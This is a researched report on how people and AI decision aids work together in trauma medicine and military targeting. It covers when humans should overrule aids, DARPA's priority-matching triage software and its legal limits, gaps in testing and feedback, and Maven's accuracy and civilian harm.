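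Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a simpler version of this condition. If the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps any answer on which they agree, the pair beats the aid exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the clinician overrules the aid in 10 of 100 cases and is right in six, the pair gains six correct decisions and loses four, which raises accuracy from the aid's 85% to 87%. A clinician who chose at random which disagreements to overrule would be right in only 12 of 29, or 41%, and each override would lower the pair's accuracy on average.

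A person and an aid have less to gain from working together if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if both rely on the same poor scan or drone video. Suppose a clinician and an aid are each as accurate as before, but both are wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3%. They now disagree in only 15% of cases, the clinician must settle two-thirds of those correctly to match the aid's accuracy, and the team's highest possible accuracy falls from 97% to 90%. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate aids might therefore do better with the one whose mistakes its staff find easier to recognise.

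### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.27, when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most urgent decisions.

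The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were the stronger party, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

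Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that people tend to give their own opinion too much weight, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. This does little harm when people are usually right, but it wastes good advice when the AI is better. However, this tendency can't explain the bird result, because people must have recognised many of the AI's correct answers to reach 90%.

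Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and found much the same. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on far less evidence. AI agents also found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

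Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This is promising for emergencies, where software could track a child's blood loss while the team leader manages the airway. But the researchers call these analyses exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Clinical studies show more directly where the gains are lost. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last column of the table below comes from their counts of cases in which the doctor kept an answer that contradicted the AI.

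| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctor right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk on bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
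| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The pairs achieved complementarity in the last three studies, where doctors were more accurate than the AI and were usually right to overrule it. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than not. The large gain on spinal X-rays is less certain than the others because that study was by far the smallest. Doctors in that study also sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, so some of the gain may have come simply from looking at the X-rays again.

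A decision aid can help people choose when to overrule it by expressing less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their correct answers from their wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, participants using it were more likely to outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone. The study measured how informative the confidence was by the area under the curve, which is the chance that an AI is more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one. In the researchers' model, each 0.1 increase in this measure was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the team's accuracy, relative to the better of the person and the AI.

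### When the aid is much better than its user

As an aid improves, its user has fewer mistakes to correct and finds them harder to spot. In the table, the aid's accuracy rises while the clinician's stays at 80%, and their errors are independent of each other.

| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Clinician right when they disagree | Share to settle correctly to match the aid | Best possible result |
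|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29 | 41% | 59% | 97% |
| 95% | 23 | 17% | 83% | 99% |
| 99% | 21 | 4% | 96% | 99.8% |

The clinician still disagrees with the best of these aids in about one case in five, but is wrong in nearly all of those disagreements. The clinician may not notice this, because the disagreements feel much the same as they did with the weaker aid. Someone who learned to overrule the 85% version sensibly could therefore do harm by overruling its successor just as often.

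On some diagnostic tasks, language models alone already do much better than physicians who use them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it got little of the possible improvement.

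Campagner and colleagues call this kind of failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that people working with a strong aid rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. In their own data, though, doctors seem to have relied on the AI too little. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, doctors who began with the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. Doctors who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 16% to 41% of the time. Recording their own answer first may have made them less likely to switch, as it did in the timed experiments.

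A person can improve on even a very accurate aid if they have information it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, however good it is. Similarly, in a trauma room, a parent might mention that the child has a clotting disorder that isn't in the record. Suppose a clinician overrules a 95% accurate aid only for facts like this, three times in 100 cases, and is right twice. Together, the clinician and the aid are then 96% accurate.

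A clinician who overrules the aid because the child "doesn't look like a bleeder" has weaker grounds, since the aid may already have used the signs behind that impression. But experts can't always explain what they have noticed, so requiring them to name a fact the aid hadn't used would suppress some good judgements. The better the aid, the more likely such a rule is to prevent more mistakes than it causes.

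Chess shows how a partnership can lose its value. Cohen and colleagues recall that in 2005, amateurs working with computers beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. In medicine and targeting, unlike in chess, the software doesn't have all the relevant information, so people will remain useful for as long as they can find out things that it can't.

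### Junior staff, leaders and the screen

Most of these experiments paired one person with one aid, but a trauma room or command post has many people of different ranks. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, report that groups under time pressure focus on finishing and reaching agreement, and consider fewer alternatives. A recommendation on a shared screen gives such groups something to agree on before anyone has spoken.

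This may make it harder for junior staff to object. A junior surgeon who thinks the aid is wrong has to contradict both the software and any senior colleague who has accepted its advice. The surgeon would be blamed personally for a delay caused by a mistaken objection, but would share the blame with the whole team for staying silent when the aid was wrong. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with AI. The officer on the *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner got only a raised hand in reply.

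Silence also misleads the leader. Suppose an aid is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, and a junior surgeon has doubts in nine of those and in eight of the other 85. If the junior always speaks up, the aid is wrong in only about 7% of the cases where nobody objects, so the leader can take some reassurance from silence. If the junior voices only a third of these doubts, that figure rises to about 13%. This is hardly better than 15%, but the leader may think that a colleague has checked the advice.

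Discussion can help when people feel able to disagree. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups classified mushrooms with an AI's help. Explanations helped the groups resist wrong advice and improved their accuracy, but individuals benefited less. However, the groups took longer and were no better at accepting correct advice. Classifying mushrooms involves no chain of command, so the benefit might be smaller where one person gives the orders.

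Overruling the aid can hurt a leader's reputation even when it improves the team's decisions. The clinician who overruled it ten times and was right in six raised the pair's score from 85% to 87%, but colleagues also saw four cases in which the aid was right and the clinician was wrong. They may not notice all six successes, because when a child recovers without a transfusion, nobody can be sure the child would have done worse with one. A leader who follows wrong advice can at least say that the aid recommended it. Leaders who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to overrule the aid less often than they should.

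The National Academies committee notes that trust in a technology also spreads through reputation and gossip, including among people who don't use it. One story about a surgeon who ignored the software and lost a patient could affect how a whole department responds to the next disagreement with the software. Staff could also lose respect for a leader who always follows the software. Either loss of confidence matters in an emergency, because a nurse who doubts an order may hesitate before carrying it out.

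Leaders can reduce the damage by giving a reason when they overrule the aid. Saying "The cuff was loose, so that pressure is wrong" takes a few seconds and gives the nurse who placed the cuff a chance to disagree. If a leader says only "I don't think so," colleagues have to choose between the leader's authority and the software's record.

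## Handing a decision to a system that shares one's priorities

If a team leader and a decision aid disagree about a blood pressure reading, someone can check the cuff. But two experienced medics can agree on every reading and still disagree about whom to treat first. One may go to the soldier who will die soonest, and the other to the three who are most likely to live. A Simons Center report on military ethics (2026) warns that medical and military aims can also conflict in a large war, when there would be far more casualties than staff could treat.

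When experts disagree on the right answer, nobody can score a decision aid simply on how often it is right. In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, is testing whether trust can instead rest on the software sharing its user's priorities. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust more narrowly than this report has so far, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

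### How the programme matches software to a medic

The programme can match software to a group of experts or to one person. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* quotes Viktoria Greanya, chief scientist at a partner organisation, who says that people decide in different ways and that the AI should match "the specific person who’s delegating". Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how one team does this:

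1. The researchers choose attributes on which experts differ. One is "volume of life", or how far a medic tries to save the most people, even if that means leaving the worst injured.
2. Each medic works through short scenarios that force a choice on one attribute. A typical scenario shows two casualties and five courses of action.
3. The researchers turn the answers into a profile of how often, and how strongly, the medic leans each way.
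4. Engineers tune software to make decisions that fit a given profile.
5. A formula compares the software's profile with the medic's and gives an alignment score.
6. The medic sees decisions by an unnamed decision-maker, then rates how much they trust it and whether they would delegate to it.

At first, the team described each person's attribute with a single number. Alignment scores then bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that the researchers had written to match perfectly. They switched to comparing the whole spread of answers, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

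divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

In a simple case, P is the share of the medic's answers that are of each kind, and Q is the same for the software. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a medic favours saving the most lives in 80% of scenarios. Software that does so in 60% has a divergence of about 0.03, and software that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

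The medic and the software can match perfectly on this measure and still make different decisions. If each chooses to save the most lives in 80% of scenarios, but they make their exceptions in different scenarios, the divergence is 0 even though they disagree in 40% of them.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, steered language models' decisions without retraining the models. Their instructions defined an attribute, such as fairness, and described how someone high or low in it would behave. To get a "high fairness" decision, they asked the model five times with the "high" instructions and five times with the "low" ones. Each "high" answer added a vote for the option chosen, and each "low" answer subtracted one. On 62 triage scenarios, the best model matched the intended level about half the time without instructions, and 83% to 86% of the time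 with instructions and voting.

That was a small model from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. The scenarios were also easier to classify than most decisions about real casualties, because they were written so that anyone who knew the definitions could tell which answer was "high" and which was "low".

### One choice under two sets of priorities

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration of this kind of software in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. With its ordinary settings, the software chooses the thief to be treated first because of the injuries. When set to value "moral desert", it chooses the other person because they have more "moral merit".

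The software company Kitware later separated rating the options from choosing between them. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. The table applies this to the thief's case, with invented ratings from 0 to 1. Medic A cares little about merit (0.2) and a lot about following protocol (0.8), while Medic B cares a lot about merit (0.8) and less about protocol (0.4). An option's distance from the target is the sum of the differences on the two attributes.

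| | Merit | Protocol | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Software tuned to medic A treats the thief, while software tuned to medic B treats the other person. This formula doesn't directly measure how badly either is hurt. Suppose the thief has minutes to live and the other person has a broken wrist. Unless the language model changes its ratings, medic B's software still treats the person with the broken wrist first, though medic B almost certainly wouldn't. A profile can show when a medic would let the severity of an injury outweigh other priorities only if the scenarios included injuries that far apart.

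### Whether a closer match raised trust

Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust in their first full test, whose 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. The test covered two attributes, volume of life and "quality of life", the second being a preference for patients who would recover well enough to live normally. The researchers thought that about 12 scenarios per attribute were too few, and that participants often lacked the information to apply their priorities with confidence.

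For the next study, the researchers added an estimate of injury severity for each casualty. Alignment now predicted trust and willingness to delegate for volume of life, but not clearly for quality of life. They then rescored the same answers by comparing them with those of a larger group, and alignment predicted both outcomes for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but revising a measure after a weak result makes a chance link more likely, so the quality-of-life finding needs to be tested on new people.

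The programme's evaluators report firmer results in a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They analysed 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and measured four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** putting patients who were not to blame first.
- **Affiliation focus:** putting one's own unit first.
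- **Personal safety:** avoiding danger to oneself.
- **Search or stay:** looking for more casualties rather than staying with the current ones.

Participants rated software that closely matched them, software that matched them poorly and an untuned baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The evaluators had also chosen the best and worst matches available, which tends to produce a larger correlation than a medic's ordinary choice of systems would.

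The preference was much clearer when participants had to choose between two systems. They picked the aligned software over the baseline in 85% of decisions. Kitware gives the same figure as the programme's target, up from 60%. People may notice a difference more easily when comparing two systems directly than when rating each one. But this was a forced choice, so a medic who would have delegated to neither still had to pick one. The baseline was also untuned software, whereas a medic's real alternative may be a colleague.

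In October 2025, British and American scientists ran further trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The army's 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a website on British airborne forces. According to the UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers measured each participant's priorities at a desktop and then in virtual reality, in simulated incidents with many casualties. An AI then made decisions as a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed these decisions and judged whether they would delegate to the "medic". They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

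Hiding the AI kept participants' opinions of the technology from affecting the result. In the field, though, medics would know they were delegating to an AI, and some might refuse for that reason alone. The government's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

### Agreement and explanations

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study for the same programme, compared the effect of agreement with that of explanations. The participants were 263 civilians with no triage training. Each made a triage choice and then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. One group saw its explanation automatically, another had to press a button to see it, and a third got none.

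Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it made the same choice as they had. The odds of a higher trust rating were 87% higher (odds ratio 1.87, p = 0.02), with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 225% based on the study's standard error. The odds were 36% lower when participants had no explanation than when they could open one with a button (odds ratio 0.64, p = 0.10). That result is compatible with anything from a large loss of trust to a slight gain, so the study doesn't establish whether explanations affect trust.

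Smith and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. The tests for such a pattern were far from significant (p = 0.89 and p = 0.36). The estimate for the group without explanations points the other way, since having no explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating more when the AI had disagreed with the participant (multiplying them by 0.64) than when it had agreed (0.64 × 1.41, or about 0.90).

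### From "it decides as I would" to "I may delegate to it"

Suppose a medic has seen the software make the same choice they would have made in every scenario so far. Before delegating to it, the medic would still need to know that it will keep doing so in new cases and that it assesses injuries correctly. The medic's own priorities must also be ones the law allows a medic to apply.

Past agreement between two decision-makers is weak evidence that they will agree in new cases, because they can make the same choice for different reasons. One system may treat a wounded villager first because the villager can be saved, and another because the villager had helped the unit. The two will choose differently when a villager who can be saved has helped the enemy.

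*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A questionnaire measured the values of 121 people, who then chose which of three AI advisers to ask: one matched only the decision their values favoured, one shared their values but argued for the opposite decision, and one matched both. People most often chose the adviser that shared their values but argued for the opposite decision (40% of choices).

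When people considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched on both, but they also became more reluctant to use any of them. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which to let act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and had no time pressure, but these choices show that people can want advice from a system that shares their values and still not want it to act for them.

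Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse when it is rational to delegate decisions to an AI system. They prove that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the system's values are almost identical to the person's and the person defers completely to its beliefs. Complete deference means that when the person learns that the system expects an outcome to be at least as good as a certain level, the person comes to expect the same. Delegating a limited kind of decision requires much less. A system with somewhat different values can be the better choice if it is more accurate or has options that the person lacks.

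Suppose that any reasonable set of priorities gives the same answer in 80 of 100 triage decisions, and that priorities matter in the other 20. One system always shares the medic's priorities but assesses injuries correctly only 75% of the time. Another shares them in only half of the 20 contested cases but assesses injuries correctly 95% of the time. If a good decision needs a correct assessment and, in contested cases, shared priorities, the first system makes 75 decisions that the medic would endorse with full information. The second makes about 86 (76 uncontested and 9.5 contested), so a medic who chose by alignment score would pick the worse system.

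Willingness to delegate, like reliance, is an imperfect measure of trust. A medic with 40 casualties may hand decisions to software they distrust rather than leave people unseen. In the programme's studies described here, participants said whether they would delegate, but no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

### Copied mistakes and welcome answers

Software that learns from a medic's choices may copy mistakes as well as priorities. For example, one medic might leave a quiet patient until last because they missed internal bleeding, while another might do so because they saw the bleeding and judged that the patient couldn't be saved. Both medics can get the same profile because they made the same choice, so software tuned to the first medic would copy their mistake as if it reflected their priorities.

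Developers can reduce this problem by tuning only the priorities and leaving the assessment of injuries to a separately tested model. Cohn and colleagues moved toward this by giving everyone the same estimate of severity. But the priorities may also be biased. Cohn and colleagues warn that software tuned to a strong quality-of-life preference could push severely disabled patients down the list. Delegation can spread such a bias. If ten medics treat 20 patients each and one medic is biased, the bias affects 20 patients, but it affects all 200 if software tuned to that medic sorts them.

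People may also delegate to whatever agrees with them. The civilians in the pilot study trusted an AI more when it made the same choices as they did, even though they had no training in triage and their agreement with the AI was no evidence that it was good at triage. Agreement may still be informative where the dispute is about values. People can want a decision-maker who shares their values without wanting flattery, and many of Park and colleagues' participants chose an adviser that argued against the decision their values favoured. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether medics still delegate to closely aligned software when it makes obvious medical errors.

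### Priorities that the law rules out

Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. It protects the enemy's wounded as well as one's own. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds Britain but not the United States, forbids any distinction among the wounded on grounds other than medical ones. On a plain reading, these rules exclude some of the attributes that the programme measures:

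| Priority | May software act on it? |
|---|---|
| Own unit first | No |
| Blameless patients first | No |
| Patients who will recover well first | Only as far as this reflects the medical benefit of treatment, not a lower value placed on disabled people |
| Most lives saved | Generally yes, when there isn't enough care for everyone |
| Search for more casualties or stay | Generally yes, if the aim is to reach those in greatest need |

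A medic may accept danger for themselves, but software tuned to that medic's priorities could send somebody else under fire.

The programme's defenders can reply that measuring a preference differs from building it into a system that treats patients. Medics in the British trial were asked about comrades only where the injuries were comparable, so their answers show how they break ties. Favouring comrades only in ties does less harm, but it is still unlawful because the rule has no exception for ties. Software could break ties by choosing the patient a medic can reach soonest, or by choosing at random.

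Cohn and colleagues say that personalised software must stay within official doctrine. A designer could therefore have it sort casualties by medical need first, and apply a medic's priorities only to the choices the law leaves open. A designer could also tune software to a protocol instead of a person. Kitware (2025) describes a test of this approach on more than 10,000 synthetic casualties, using three standard triage methods.

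Such software might follow the law more consistently than a frightened medic whose friend is among the wounded. But it would score worse on alignment with a medic who puts comrades first, and that medic might be less willing to delegate to it. If the programme judged systems only by those two measures, it would penalise this one for obeying the law.

### When casualties outnumber medics

Smith and colleagues describe how a small team at a hospital near the 2017 Las Vegas concert shooting had to sort more than 200 people with gunshot wounds within hours. They argue that some decisions of this kind must be made within seconds, so waiting for a person to make them would lead to deaths. *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems* makes a related case for urgent research, because a large war could produce more casualties than medical services can handle and require more expertise than they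 have.

Suppose three medics face 60 casualties and each medic takes a minute to assess one person, so the last person waits 20 minutes. Six of the casualties will die unless someone reaches them within 10 minutes. If the medics work in no particular order, they will reach about three of the six in time. Now suppose software reads sensors on all 60 at once and flags five of the six, along with five people who are in no immediate danger. The medics can assess all ten within four minutes, so they reach at least five of the six in time.

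The medics have to let the software set the order, because checking it would require seeing everyone first. The example leaves out treatment time, but the software could miss another one or two of the six and still do better than chance. The software is useful because it is fast and accurate, and it would be just as useful to a medic with quite different priorities.

Medics can let a system choose the order in which casualties are assessed and still decide treatment themselves. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a British project for a drone that gives medics information about casualties, and considers how much authority over the decision the medics keep. Priorities matter more once the medics know who is dying and don't have enough blood for all of them. A senior medical officer could set the rule for that choice before the battle, with a lawyer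 present, so that patients' chances would not depend on which medic's priorities the software shared.

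## How medicine and the military differ in testing, feedback and accountability

A hospital and an army could buy equally accurate software and still have very different grounds for trusting it. The hospital can give it to some teams and not others, compare how their patients recover, and publish the result. The army has to rely mainly on exercises, and after a real strike it may never find out who was in the building it hit. The law also treats doctors' and commanders' mistakes very differently.

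### Testing before use

Researchers can test a medical aid on real patients as long as nobody gets worse care than usual. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, dispatchers who saw no alert handled calls as they always had.

Researchers outside the company that makes a medical product can also check it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on the records of about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic later overhauled the model.

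Medicine doesn't always use its advantage in testing. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, including all 54 that the researchers considered high-risk, the makers reported only tests on old records. The two fields therefore differ partly in the testing they could do, and less in the testing they routinely do.

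An army cannot ethically bomb buildings at random to measure how often its software is right, but it can run a trial in an exercise. It can give the software to half of the teams and score every team against a script that specifies which vehicles are hostile. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The weakness of any exercise is that the scriptwriters decide what the enemy looks like, and a real enemy may look different.

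Much of the evidence from weapons testing stays secret. Congress created a Pentagon office in 1983 to evaluate weapons independently of the people who buy them. The office publishes an annual report but keeps many details classified. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size.

A doctor who doubts the Epic model can read the Michigan study, but a targeting officer may have only a superior's word that a tool has passed its tests. The West Point cadets also could not check the descriptions of testing that influenced them. Some military secrecy about test results is justified. If an army published a study showing that its software misses tanks in snow, the enemy would move its tanks when it snowed.

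Armies may also find it harder than hospitals to gather enough test cases. When testers find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The targeting tool in the earlier example would have to wrongly flag fewer than two in every 1,000 harmless buildings before its flag alone could justify a strike. To show that, testers would have to run it on about 1,500 harmless buildings with no mistakes, and the buildings would have to be typical of the place where the army will fight. A group of hospitals might see 1,500 suitable patients in a few months, but an army may not know where it will fight next, and so which buildings to test.

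### How soon mistakes come to light

If a trauma team withholds blood from a bleeding child, the child usually gets worse within minutes or hours. After a strike on a house, the people who knew who was inside may be dead, or may live somewhere the attacker's investigators can't go.

On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to admit the two deaths, as The Intercept (2019) reported. A Pentagon inquiry, described by the Pulitzer Center (2023), accepted that the two had died but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. That finding should worry an evaluator more than a broken rule would, because it suggests that the procedures themselves can lead to civilian deaths. Neither account mentions AI, but a wrong recommendation from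 an AI aid would be just as hard to discover.

The Pentagon sometimes acknowledges large numbers of civilian deaths. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), it accepted that death toll in a report on attacks in Yemen the year before. But in Somalia, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com.

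It can take even longer to learn what the software did. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that, according to the survivor, who lost an arm, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and Maven's role became public only in 2026. If the survivor is right, the attack was a mistake even though Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of how well the software finds vehicles would have counted the detection as a success.

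People cannot calibrate their trust in an AI aid by experience if they do not learn when it was wrong. Suppose two aids each give wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases, and hospital staff recognise eight of those mistakes while a strike cell recognises two. The staff will think their aid is 92% reliable, close to the true 90%, but the cell will think its aid is 98% reliable. The more carefully the cell's members match their trust to what they have seen, the more firmly they will believe the wrong figure.

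Late feedback may also lead people to correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video game players command one side in a simulated sea battle. One AI adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy carrier. Players made one decision a minute, had 30 seconds to make it, and saw their final score after up to seven minutes.

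The defence adviser gave the more harmful advice. It favoured sending aircraft out immediately and all together, but players scored better when they sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who kept the same approach to defence often delayed their attacks, against the other adviser's recommendations. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

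The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. The researchers inferred blame from what players did next, but a player who holds back an attack may just want more aircraft for defence. No group received immediate feedback for comparison, and a running score was on screen throughout, so the results can't show that delay caused the mistake. The published coefficients also imply that the main test of attack timing used only 27 pairs of games, and the test appears to compare how many pairs began with each timing, not how often players changed it. A real command that learns of a wrongful strike a year later has a harder problem than these players did, because the fault could lie in the map, the sensor, the software, the analyst or the approval procedure, and the people involved may have moved to other jobs.

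Feedback comes faster in medicine than in the military, but it can be wrong. When a nurse acts on a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the record may not show whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. The outcome that developers choose to predict can also be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were, and daily feedback on costs would never have revealed the error. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

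Air defence, by contrast, can give an army better feedback than many hospitals get. A crew can fire at target drones on a range, and its equipment records every track, as the tapes from the *Vincennes* did. But people may still disagree about what happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriots had succeeded in over 70% of engagements with Iraqi missiles in Saudi Arabia and over 40% in Israel. Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of all engagements.

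### Opponents who adapt

An enemy who learns how a targeting aid works can make it less accurate without tampering with it. Suppose the aid finds 45 of 50 missile trucks and flags almost nothing else. The enemy then puts out 100 inflatable copies, and the aid flags half of them as trucks. It now flags 95 objects, of which 45 are real, so its warnings have gone from nearly always right to right less than half the time.

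The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could cause AI software to kill the wrong people so that a host country would restrict or expel American forces.

Changes in a hospital can make its AI models less reliable. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed which patients it was treating. A new laboratory machine or a new way of recording vital signs can cause the same problem and be harder to notice. However, the hospital can retest the model on recent patients, who, unlike a military adversary,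 are not trying to defeat it.

Some military settings are more deceptive than others. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in open skies and at sea but can't replace human judgment in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded. The episode supports the point that ground combat is deceptive, but it also raises doubts about relying on human judgment, since people made this mistake without any AI.

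### The published figures on Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now dated. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, published by Bloomberg in February 2024, Katrina Manson reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The first version had been less accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, cites Manson's later book as reporting accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

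The 2024 percentages don't measure how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, or how well analysts did with its help. They also don't account for how many images need checking. An analyst who is right about 84% of the tanks they look at will still miss most of the tanks in 10,000 images if they have time to open only 500. Maven has changed a great deal since 2024, so neither percentage describes the system that US forces used against Iran.

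Airwars's November 2026 analysis looks instead at what happened to civilians. It relies on Manson's finding that Maven reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017, and compares the two years before with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
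| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

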